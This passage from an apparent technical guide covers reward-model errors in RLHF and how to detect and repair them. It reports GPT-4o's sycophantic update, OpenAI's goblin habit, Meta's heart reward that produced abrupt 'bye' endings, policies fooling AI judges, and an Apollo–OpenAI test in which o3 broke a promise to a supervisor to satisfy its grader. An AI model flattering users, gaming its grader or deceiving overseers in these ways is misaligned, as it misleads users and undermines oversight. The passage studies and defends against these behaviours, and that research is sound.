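With invented coefficients of a = 0.6 and b = 0.1, best-of-n peaks at d = 3, a KL divergence of 9, with a gain of 0.9. The KL divergence of best-of-n is about ln n − 1, so reaching this peak requires choosing among about 22,000 responses. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^1.5 ≈ 4.5, a KL divergence of 20, again with a gain of 0.9. The gain falls to 0.39 at a KL divergence of 100 and to zero at 148.

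Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it also predicted the results up to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same for every size of reward model, while b fell as the reward models grew. In the invented example, lowering b from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to 106 and raises the best gain from 0.9 to 1.5.

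Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same point, so a safe limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other. The 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the smaller one and so gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence without improving the gold score, so it acted much like stopping training earlier. The researchers caution that this last result may depend on their settings.

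They also distinguish two kinds of error. In the first, the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, so selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for high noise. The gold reward then rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. If the gold reward has a variance of 1 and the noise 0.5, the gold reward rises two thirds as much as the proxy. For the gold reward to fall, the error must grow as the policy moves into unfamiliar responses. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the reward model's training data, so that it learns to favour length without limit. The researchers attribute most of the decline they saw to this second kind of error.

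The experiments used GPT-3 models and took the gold reward from another model, so they leave out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. That mismatch would add to the problem in practice.

### How much optimisation the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and that more data helped after that, but they found no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

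√(min(log M, K))

The smaller of log M and K limits the gain. In the proof, every possible response has an independent gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a random fraction p of these responses is relevant, and the policy must choose one of them.

K limits how much a policy can gain by selecting high-reward responses. The reference policy in the proof chooses responses without knowing their rewards. Choosing the best of N random responses instead gives a KL divergence of about ln N from the reference, and if rewards are normally distributed, the best one is about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. More generally, no policy within a KL divergence of K from the reference can gain more than σ√(2K).

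M limits the policy's gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons provide no information about other responses, so the policy can do no better than find the best of those 2pM, for a gain of at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

A policy can come close to these limits. Comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses takes no more than M comparisons and reveals their full ranking. The policy can then select the best relevant response from a random subset small enough to stay within K. For large M and K, this comes within a factor of √2 of the upper limit. With noisy labels, the result has the same form but a different constant.

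The theorem explains why gains stop, but not why they reverse. The proxy in the proof makes the best possible use of the comparisons, so optimising it past that point leaves the gold reward unchanged. A real reward model also makes errors that better use of the same data would have avoided, and optimising against those errors can lower the gold reward.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model labelled 300 pairs of responses per prompt. The researchers trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these labelled pairs. They used each proxy to choose among as many as 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any level of selection.

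For the smallest proxy, a line in √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3 per cent for a line in √M and 57.1 per cent for one in M. Across all ten combinations of model size, label noise and selection method, √(log M) explained between 94.7 and 99.2 per cent. A line in log M fitted almost as well, at 99.0 per cent for the smallest proxy, and fitted slightly better than √(log M) when the researchers added noise that reversed a third of that proxy's labels. The two curves have nearly the same shape over this range of M, so the data support slow, logarithmic growth more firmly than they support the square root.

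Adding more comparisons helps little. Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 1,000 to 100,000 raises √(ln M) from 2.63 to 3.39, or 29 per cent. Going from 10,000 to a million raises it by 22 per cent. These percentages leave out p and the constant in the fitted line, so a measured gain could differ, but most of the benefit clearly comes early. The amount of optimisation that the data can support also grows slowly, because multiplying the comparisons by 100 adds only 4.6 to ln M and therefore to the useful KL divergence.

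That limit shouldn't be applied directly to reinforcement learning. Taken literally, it implies that the Anthropic run with a KL divergence of about 25 would have needed e^25, or about 72 billion, comparisons. But reinforcement learning uses KL divergence much less efficiently than best-of-n. Aouad and colleagues also didn't train any policies or use human preferences. They simulated the KL-penalised optimum by reweighting the sampled responses.

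### A learned copy of a strong judge

Sun and colleagues trained policies with scores from a strong judge and, in a further experiment, with scores from a weaker reward model. The judge, which has 340 billion parameters, also evaluated the finished policies. They trained the weaker model only on the judge's preference pairs, then used its scores in online training. This second setup is closer to ordinary practice, where a reward model has to imitate its human judges.

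The table gives the percentage of AlpacaEval prompts on which the judge preferred the trained policy to its starting point:

| Policy and loss | Judge's own scores (%) | Learned reward model's scores (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 8B, KL distance | 77.9 | 58.5 |
| 8B, squared distance | 74.8 | 56.7 |
| 70B, KL distance | 85.5 | 52.2 |
| 70B, squared distance | 76.1 | 53.8 |

The learned model's scores kept rising during training while the judge's scores fell. The researchers selected checkpoints by the judge's scores on separate prompts, so the table probably shows the policies near their best, and longer training would have given worse results.

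DPO on the judge's stored pairs did better than either version with the learned reward model, by at least 13 points for the 8-billion-parameter policy and 28 for the larger one. The policy therefore benefited much more from learning directly from the judge's labels than from learning through a reward model trained on them. Online training moves the policy towards new responses, where the learned model's errors have more influence, and their effect may have outweighed the usual advantage of fresh data.

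The researchers made no special effort to build a good reward model and left that to later work. Their result shows how badly a simple imitation of the judge can perform, but not that every learned reward model would fail. The result also adds to the evidence from RewardBench 2, where reward models with good benchmark scores sometimes produced poor policies.

### Errors that do no harm

Tilting describes the policy at the end of training, but what happens during training also matters, because a policy can produce mediocre responses for a long time before it produces good ones. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses this process for policy gradient methods, such as PPO and GRPO, and shows that some reward-model errors are harmless and a few even help.

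In their simplest setting, where changing one response's probability does not directly favour or penalise any other, the update pushes each response up or down by

push = current probability × (score − average score)

A common response with a fairly good score can get a much larger update than a rare one with the best score. In one experiment, the best response has a true reward of 1 and a starting probability of 5 per cent. A mediocre response has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 50 per cent, and three bad responses, each with a reward of −1, share the remaining 45 per cent. The average reward is 0, so the update for each response is its probability times its reward. This is 0.05 × 1.0 = 0.05 for the best response and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for the mediocre one, eight times as much. The policy concentrates on the mediocre response, and the best response becomes even rarer.

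Suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1 as well. The average falls to −0.9, so the best response gets a push of 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095 and the mediocre one gets 0.5 × (−0.1) = −0.05. The policy now moves straight towards the best response, and it makes faster progress than it did with the correct reward, even though the error is serious.

Shang and colleagues prove that the error can shorten training by an arbitrarily large amount if the best response is rare enough at the start. If that response starts with probability q, training with the correct reward takes at least a constant times q^(−14/13), while training with the error takes at most a constant times 1/q.

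The analysis leads to this classification:

| Error | Usual effect on training |
|---|---|
| A poor response scores higher than the best one | Harmful: the policy can settle on the poor response |
| A common, poor response gets a middling score | Harmful: the policy can stall on it |
| A wrong score is still below the policy's average | Benign, unless the response is really the best |
| A response the policy almost never writes gets a wrong score | Benign for a limited amount of training |
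| A common, mediocre response gets a low score | Can be beneficial: the policy moves past it |

In the running example, a ranking error between C and D would be harmless. C has a quality score of 0.55 and D has 0.50. If the reward model gave D 0.60, it would wrongly rank D above C, but both would still score below the four-response average of 0.69 and lose probability.

Errors in the reward for a rare response take longer to do damage, but rarity doesn't protect against them permanently. The proof guarantees that the error has little effect only if the response's starting probability is below a threshold, and that threshold shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. With the simplest settings, each extra unit of training time makes the threshold about 22,000 times smaller. The claim about rare responses is therefore consistent with the tilting table, where a habit found in one response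 in 10,000 can take over after enough training.

The theory covers a single prompt, a simplified policy and exact gradients, and its conclusions depend heavily on how similar the responses are. A mediocre response need not be an obstacle if making it more likely also makes the best response more likely, but the policy may never reach the best response if the effect is the opposite.

The researchers also looked for the same stalling in a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B. They added two instructions to each prompt, such as starting the response with a verb, and a program checked whether the model followed them. One version of the reward gave half a point for each instruction, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier than the other at the start, training with half points could teach the model only the easier one. Withholding credit from mediocre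 responses was risky too, because good ones were rare. The all-or-nothing reward taught the model both instructions in about half the runs and neither in the other half, probably because the model produced too few fully correct responses to learn from.

### Harm-aware accuracy

Ordinary ranking accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally. Shang and colleagues propose a harm-aware version that forgives a mistake if the rejected response scores below the policy's own average. A comparison counts as correct when

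rejected score < the larger of (chosen score, policy's average score)

In the example of C and D, ordinary accuracy would count D's score of 0.60 as a mistake because it is above C's 0.55, but harm-aware accuracy would not, because 0.60 is below the average of 0.69. To calculate harm-aware accuracy, a developer has to sample responses from the policy and score them. The researchers used ten for each prompt.

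They tested it by training four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models, three times per combination. ArmoRM served as the gold reward. They checked how well each kind of accuracy predicted which reward models produced the largest gains. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted better than ordinary accuracy, and a developer who used it to pick a reward model would usually have given up less of the possible gain. The pattern was similar with another gold reward model and with a GPT model as the judge. Giving more weight to responses the policy was likely to write did not consistently help.

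The predictions were still poor, with correlations that stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative. With only 13 reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.56 to be statistically significant, so none of these would be reliable evidence alone. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 prompts correlated negatively with the gains and predicted them much less well than accuracy on the training prompts did. This supports the earlier advice to test a reward model on the prompts and responses it will score in training.

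Harm-aware accuracy also excludes errors in any pair whose rejected response scores below average, even if the reward model scores an excellent chosen response below average too. Training would then make that excellent response less likely. If the test pairs come from models much weaker than the policy, most rejected responses may score below average, and the reward model will look accurate whatever its faults. A developer should use harm-aware accuracy alongside the ordinary measure.

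### Which errors to look for first

The most urgent errors to fix are high scores on poor responses that the policy already produces. The first update strongly reinforces these responses, and under a weak KL penalty they can come to dominate the policy's output. Poor responses with middling scores are the next priority if they are common, because training can stall on them. Wrong rankings among responses that all score below the policy's average can usually wait.

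A developer can search for the urgent errors before training by sampling several responses to each prompt from the current policy and asking people to judge the highest-scoring one. Shapira and colleagues show that best-of-n selection amplifies habits in much the same way as KL-penalised training, so the selected responses give an early indication of what training would favour. Suppose 1 per cent of responses have a habit that the reward model overscores so much that they always rank above responses without it. The best of 16 responses will then have the habit on about 15 per cent of prompts. Judging the top response for each of 20 prompts gives a 96 per cent chance of seeing the habit at least once. A developer who judged randomly chosen responses would need to judge more than 300 of them for the same chance.

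A best-of-16 search would probably miss a habit found in one response in 10,000, because the habit would appear on only about one prompt in 600. It could still spread later in a long run or under a weak penalty, so the developer has to repeat the search during training, using new responses from the updated policy.

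## Noticing that an error has reached the policy

Training scores rise as usual after a scoring error has reached the policy, so the error can't be detected from them. It appears in the responses, either as an abrupt change in manner or as a habit that spreads from one version to the next. OpenAI and Meta have published accounts of three such cases.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

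Before launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the model generally looked good. So did its A/B tests, which give a small group of users the new version and compare their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could check their impression. It launched the model based on the positive results from users.

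The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give an independent account in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, for which the New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four employees said that users in the A/B tests preferred this version and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that this version was too eager to validate users and keep them talking.

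The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the newspaper that the tone team had opened an internal channel to discuss it. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. The restored version was one of those updates, so comparing the new version only with that one would have understated the fault.

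The cause is less certain than the sequence of events. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A few days later, it wrote that the changes together had weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. This is plausible, since any new term in a weighted sum reduces the share of the others. But OpenAI called it an "early assessment" and published neither the weights nor any training runs that left out one change at a time. Employees gave the newspaper a similar explanation, but it came from the same internal inquiry, so it isn't independent confirmation.

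### The goblins

The other OpenAI case developed over months. Beginning with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the company's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how staff traced the habit. After users complained that the model was overfamiliar, staff checked it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked them to include the word "goblin". Its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch of GPT-5.1, and the use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. Neither increase seemed alarming at the time.

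The pattern became clearer with GPT-5.4. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and the one called "Nerdy" accounted for 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of goblins. The rate of mentions per response was therefore about 78 times as high with that personality as without it. Its instructions were to use playful language, which explains some of the difference.

To find the rest of the explanation, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare responses from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with responses to the same tasks that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style scored the creature responses higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets in the audit. That percentage doesn't measure how much higher the scores were, but even a small, steady advantage can grow large in training, as the previous section explained.

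The Nerdy reward applied only to prompts with the Nerdy instructions, but as goblin mentions increased on those prompts, they increased by nearly the same proportion on prompts without the instructions. For example, if the share of responses mentioning a goblin tripled from 2 to 6 per cent with the instructions, it would also roughly triple without them, perhaps from 0.02 to 0.06 per cent.

Reused training data could spread the habit further. Developers often fine-tune a model on responses that an earlier model wrote during reinforcement learning. If the reward has made goblins more common in those responses, the next model learns the habit and mentions goblins even more often. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related tics. The Nerdy personality was never available in GPT-5.5, yet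 the model mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had.

The evidence here is better than in the sycophancy case because OpenAI measured the reward's preference directly. The spread to other prompts is still inferred from two rates that rose together, since OpenAI reported no comparison run without the Nerdy reward. The creature words in the fine-tuning data show that the loop was possible, but not how much of the increase it caused.

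### Training on user reactions at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varies the weight on the suspect reward, which neither OpenAI account does. The work was done at Meta, whose chatbot lets users add a heart to a response. Only about one response in 1,000 receives one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts, and combined it with a helpfulness model trained on expert annotators' comparisons and a safety model trained to penalise harmful responses.

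They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama policy. The weights were always 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, while the weight on hearts varied. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users:

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations (%) | Responses with "bye" (%) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4 | 0.72 |
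| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7 | 2.8 |

The 28 per cent gain is about 280 extra hearts per million responses. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.7 to 18.7 per cent. Han and colleagues describe the largest drop in helpfulness as 16 per cent, but only the differences between Bradley-Terry scores are meaningful, not their ratios. The 0.25-point gap implies that annotators would prefer the original version's answer about 56 per cent of the time.

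At the highest weight, the policy began to end conversations for no reason, and in some it wrote "bye" turn after turn. Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and in the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to have received a heart. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

The reward model predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts, and training on it did produce more of them. The mistake was treating a heart as a sign of a good answer. An A/B test that counts hearts can't expose this mistake, because it measures the same thing as the reward. OpenAI's A/B tests had a similar weakness in April 2025, because they counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also the source of the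 new reward.

### A scorer kept out of training

A developer can't use the same reward model to label the training data and to evaluate the policy trained on it, so the developer needs a held-out scorer. This can be another reward model, an AI judge or a program, as long as its scores are never used in the updates.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tested this on a policy with 8 billion parameters. During training, a cheap AI judge checked the policy's answers to medical questions against a rubric, a list of criteria for each question. Every 20 steps, this judge and a stronger one from another developer graded the same answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose at first. Around step 240, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 per cent. On science questions, the stronger judge's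 score fell about 22 points from its peak.

The size of the gap between two judges' scores means little, because one judge may be stricter. A judge that always scored 20 points too high would have a higher curve with the same shape, so a fixed bias can't make one curve rise while the other falls. A bias that changes during training could, for instance if the stronger judge gave lower scores to a style that the policy was gradually adopting. Yang and colleagues therefore also examined the criteria in dispute and the policy's responses, which had become repetitive and formulaic.

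The held-out scorer should also judge by different criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a panel of three strong AI judges from different developers. When a weak judge supplied the medical training rewards, all three panel judges rejected 39 per cent of the criteria it newly credited, rising to 65 per cent. With a strong training judge, the share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent, which suggests a better judge had largely solved the problem.

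When the panel used the rubric to compare the policy trained by the strong judge with the starting model, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts, but without the rubric it preferred the starting model on 78.4 per cent. A held-out scorer that applies only the training criteria would not have detected this reversal.

The comparison is simpler where a program can check the result. *SeekJudge* (2026), a study of models that operate a computer, recorded two verdicts on every training attempt, one from the reward model and one from fixed rules. With one reward model, the pass rate rose by 30.1 points according to that model but by only 5.1 points according to the rules.

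Agreement between two AI judges is weaker evidence. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that a policy as small as Llama-3.1-8B could learn patterns that fool much stronger judges, including GPT-4.1. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of judge errors, cites policy outputs that also fooled the held-out judge and reached a win rate of 89.6 per cent on a creative-writing benchmark.

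A held-out judge could have caught the GPT-4o fault if OpenAI had used it to check for flattery and unwarranted agreement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. A judge of general quality might have favored the update as much as the users in the A/B tests did. It would almost certainly have missed the goblins, because one mention of a goblin hardly changes an answer's quality.

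### Tracking each score separately

A total score can rise while some of its components fall. In the strong-judge medical run, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel rate several qualities on a seven-point scale. Completeness improved by 1.07 points after training, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The rubrics help explain this, because about 90 per cent of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 per cent depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content.

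A developer with a reward vector should therefore plot the average of each entry during training, along with held-out scores for the same qualities. One pattern to look for appears in Meta's table, where the heart score rises as helpfulness falls.

If OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update is right, plotting each reward separately would probably have given a warning before launch. The thumbs-up reward would have risen while the primary reward fell, or rose less than in earlier runs. The plots would not have identified the fault as sycophancy, but they would have given some numerical support to the testers' unease.

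In the goblin case, the Nerdy score would have risen, as OpenAI intended. Separate scores helped later, in the diagnosis, because OpenAI could check how each reward scored the creature words. The Nerdy reward stood out immediately. In a single combined score, other rewards could have hidden its higher scores for those words.

### Comparing high-scored and low-scored responses

OpenAI already knew which words to look for, but a developer can run the same comparison without knowing them in advance. For each prompt, the program takes the highest-scored and lowest-scored responses, then counts how many responses in each group contain each word. Suppose that, over 10,000 prompts, "goblin" appears in 60 of the highest-scored responses and 20 of the lowest-scored. If the word had no effect on the reward, a split at least this skewed toward the highest-scored responses would occur about four times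 in a million.

However, a search tests many words at once, so it can find such a split by chance. If 50,000 words were all equally common in both groups, about a fifth of searches would still find at least one. The developer should therefore confirm each finding on new prompts. The responses in the two groups should also be similar in length, because longer responses contain more words of every kind. Someone must then read the examples to check whether the word was used legitimately, as OpenAI found for most uses of "frog".

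Comparing early with late responses shows whether the policy has begun to exploit a feature. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in an AI judge so that it gave a bonus for certain words, blessings, self-praise or a particular format. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of eight training runs. They dated the start of the exploitation in each run by when two measures began to grow, the gap between the scores with and without the bonus and the share of high-scoring responses that had the planted feature.

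An AI agent then received only the prompts, responses, scores and rubrics. It compared early and late samples and found the fault in all six runs. It dated the fault to within 16 steps in five runs and to within 82 in the sixth. Monitors that examined each step in isolation missed the fault in three of the six runs. Each run had only one planted bias, which makes the task easier than finding several overlapping ones in a real system.

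The policy began exploiting different features anywhere from step 68 to step 478. On medical questions, it exploited blessings by step 68 and favoured words by step 91. Early in training, both were about as common in good answers as in bad ones. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, and the policy didn't exploit it until step 460. A developer who checks only the first few hundred steps could miss a feature that the policy exploits this late.

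This check is the most likely to have caught the goblins before launch, since OpenAI used essentially the same method to find the cause afterwards. In the GPT-4o case, word counts might have detected stock praise, but they would have missed agreement with a bad plan, which can use ordinary words and is a fault only because of what the user proposed. To detect that, the developer could have an AI model label each response as sycophantic or not, then compare how often the sycophantic label appears in high-scored and low-scored responses.

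### Reading samples

People noticed both OpenAI faults before any metric showed them. Testers objected to the GPT-4o update before launch, so reading did catch that fault, and the failure was in the decision to launch anyway. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over such concerns even when A/B tests look good. The first clues to the goblin fault were users' complaints and a researcher's own conversations. Readers who saw a single mention of a goblin could reasonably have found it charming, so reading isolated answers might not have been enough.

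People who read responses are good at finding faults that nobody has thought to measure, but poor at estimating how common those faults are. In Meta's experiment, a person who read 100 responses from each version would have seen "bye" about once in the original and three times in the most heavily trained version, a difference that could easily be chance. A reader would need about 600 responses from each version to detect the difference reliably, whereas a program can count the word in millions of responses. Han and colleagues also found that manual reading did not scale and lacked the coverage to detect finer changes.

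The two methods therefore work best together, with readers naming the suspicious features and programs counting them. Readers should see responses from the new version and older ones side by side, without knowing which is which. At least one of the older versions should predate the suspect reward. GPT-4o's immediate predecessor was already sycophantic, so comparing the April update with it would have made the update look less unusual than it was.

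### Testing whether the policy serves its grader

The checks so far look for particular faults. A policy could also learn a more general habit of working out what its grader rewards and providing that, even against the user's wishes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls this reward-seeking. In one of its examples, a user asked a model for an odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model gave an even number to satisfy the grader.

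Ordinary tests can't reveal reward-seeking when the grader and the user want the same thing, because both motives then lead to the same response. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed about each party's wishes:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, that describe a grader and another party with opposite preferences. In one set, the grader prefers a compact way of building lists in Python, and users prefer explicit loops.
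2. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same coding tasks and counted how often each used the compact form.

The measure is the difference between the two rates:

gap = rate when the grader prefers the feature − rate when the other party prefers it

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the other party's. The test needs the second party because models in early trials that described only one party's preference inferred that others shared it. They could therefore have changed their behaviour to satisfy anyone, not that party in particular.

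The researchers applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the work only by using it. The documents described the grader as rewarding either task completion or honesty, and OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite. The model broke its promise at these rates:

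| Version | Grader rewards completion (%) | Grader rewards honesty (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Early in training | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late in training | 87 | 9 | 78 |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In 14 coding tests of harmless style choices, the average gap in the grader's favour also grew during training, while the gaps between the other parties changed much less.

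To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a known party. On short Python tasks, the test identified the right party for all three. On the other three sets of tasks, the model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader, which the researchers attribute to weak training. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. The average gap rose from 33 points before that training to 86 after it in one model, and from 2 to 15 in the other.

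The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one model family. A small gap is hard to interpret, because the documents may not have changed the model's beliefs, or the model may not have recalled them during the task. The documents described an automatic code grader, so the results may not carry over to policies trained with a reward model for general helpfulness.

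This test would probably have missed both OpenAI faults, because a policy can flatter users or mention goblins out of habit, without any belief about a grader. The test is useful for catching a policy that passes the other checks because it has learned what graders look for.

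## Limiting and repairing carried-over errors

A fault in the policy can come from the reward model's scores, the labels behind them, or reused training data. Stopping training sooner is the easiest response, but it doesn't remove the source of the fault. The remedies below are in the order a developer would normally try them.

### Stopping early and capping the KL divergence

For early stopping, the program saves the policy every few dozen steps, and a held-out scorer grades each saved version on the same prompts. Once the held-out score falls several times in a row, the developer stops the run and goes back to the highest-scoring version. In the medical run from the previous section, that version came at about step 240.

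A cap on the KL divergence can be set in advance, and a pilot run can show where to put it. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a 410-million-parameter policy with a very weak KL penalty, using a much larger reward model as the gold reward. In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the divergence passed about 200, so a cap well below 200 would have prevented the collapse.

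The right cap also depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues recommend raising it in step with ln(pM), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of responses relevant to a typical prompt. A lower cap leaves some of the data's value unused, and a higher one risks overoptimisation. With 100,000 comparisons, ln(pM) is 11.5 if every response is relevant but 6.9 if one in a hundred is. These figures are for best-of-n selection, so a cap for reinforcement learning should come from a pilot run that is repeated when the dataset grows substantially.

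*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) notes that a cap on KL divergence can fail when a few responses have enormous scoring errors. Suppose the reward model scores one response 1,000 too high, and the reference policy generates that response with probability e^(−20). Raising that probability to one in a thousand adds about 1.0 to the average reward but only 0.012 to the KL divergence. The paper's method, PAR, avoids this by using the Bradley-Terry probability that the response beats a reference response as the reward. That reward can't exceed 1, so the same change would add at most 0.001 to the average.

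Limiting optimisation pressure also limits what training can achieve. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) tried different strengths of KL penalty on a summarisation task. The best setting improved the gold score, but by less than when they also corrected the reward model. *Controllable AI* (2026) similarly describes the KL penalty as limiting drift without repairing a stale or exploitable reward.

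### Removing a bias from the scores

If a reward model's fault is a preference for a simple feature, the developer may be able to remove that preference without retraining the model. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) audited five reward models for such preferences. Three came from the Skywork V2 series, including the model that led RewardBench 2. The other two were a model from the Allen Institute for AI and an older one built on DeBERTa.

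The researchers tested for length bias with a set of school maths questions. For each question, they collected a concise correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length and a correct answer nearly three times as long. A reward model without a length bias should score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often, whether the correct answer is concise or long. The DeBERTa model performed at chance when the correct answer was concise but often scored it higher when it was long. Several newer models had the opposite bias and were more likely to score the wrong answer higher when the correct one was long. Their developers had selected training data to remove the earlier bias towards long answers, and this seems to have overcorrected it.

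All five models also gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. When the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent. The models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was stated with doubt. A policy trained on such scores would learn to sound certain whether or not it was right. The audit also found that scores depended on an answer's position in a list, with deviations of 2 to 28 per cent between positions.

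To remove a bias, the researchers first find its direction in the reward model's activations, the list of numbers h just before the final layer. They average h over examples with the feature, subtract the average over matching examples without it, and scale the result to length 1. They then remove that direction, p, from every response:

h′ = h − α × (p · h) × p

With α = 1, nothing remains along p. If the final layer is a weighted sum with weights w, the effect on the score is

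new score = old score − α × (p · h) × (w · p)

The factor w · p measures how much the reward model rewards the feature. Suppose p · h is 4 for a long answer and 1 for a short one. If w · p is 0.5, the procedure subtracts 2.0 from the long answer's score and 0.5 from the short one's. If w · p is −0.5, it adds those amounts. The same procedure can therefore correct either a preference for length or a penalty on it, whereas ArmoRM's verbosity correction needs a separate verbosity score and a multiplier chosen using reference data.

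The projection narrowed the accuracy gaps in both the length and the uncertainty tests. After the uncertainty correction, every model scored the direct answer higher on questions it could judge correctly and the answer expressing doubt higher on questions it got wrong. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1 per cent with the uncertainty correction and fell to 69.3 per cent with the length correction or with all corrections together. Fein and colleagues treat any loss below five points as acceptable, which is generous because the benchmark's five leading models differ by about that much.

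The researchers also used the corrected models to choose among 64 responses to each prompt. On general instructions, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the length-adjusted win rate improved for four of the five models. On maths, the accuracy of the chosen answers rose from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent. They didn't train any policies with the corrected scores.

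Removing a direction can also remove useful information. In a test of whether reward models rewarded high stated confidence only when the answer was correct, full projection raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. Half-strength projection (α = 0.5) left the second model's correlation unchanged. A developer should therefore tune α separately for each reward model and each bias.

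Sycophancy resisted the method. The researchers took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added the user's own suggestion to the prompt. Ideally, the model should never favour a wrong suggestion and always favour a right one:

| Reward model | Favours the user's wrong answer (%) | Favours the user's right answer (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 23.7 | 95.9 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 30.8 | 89.3 |
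| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43.1 | 84.0 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 58.3 | 99.6 |
| DeBERTa | 63.3 | 60.2 |

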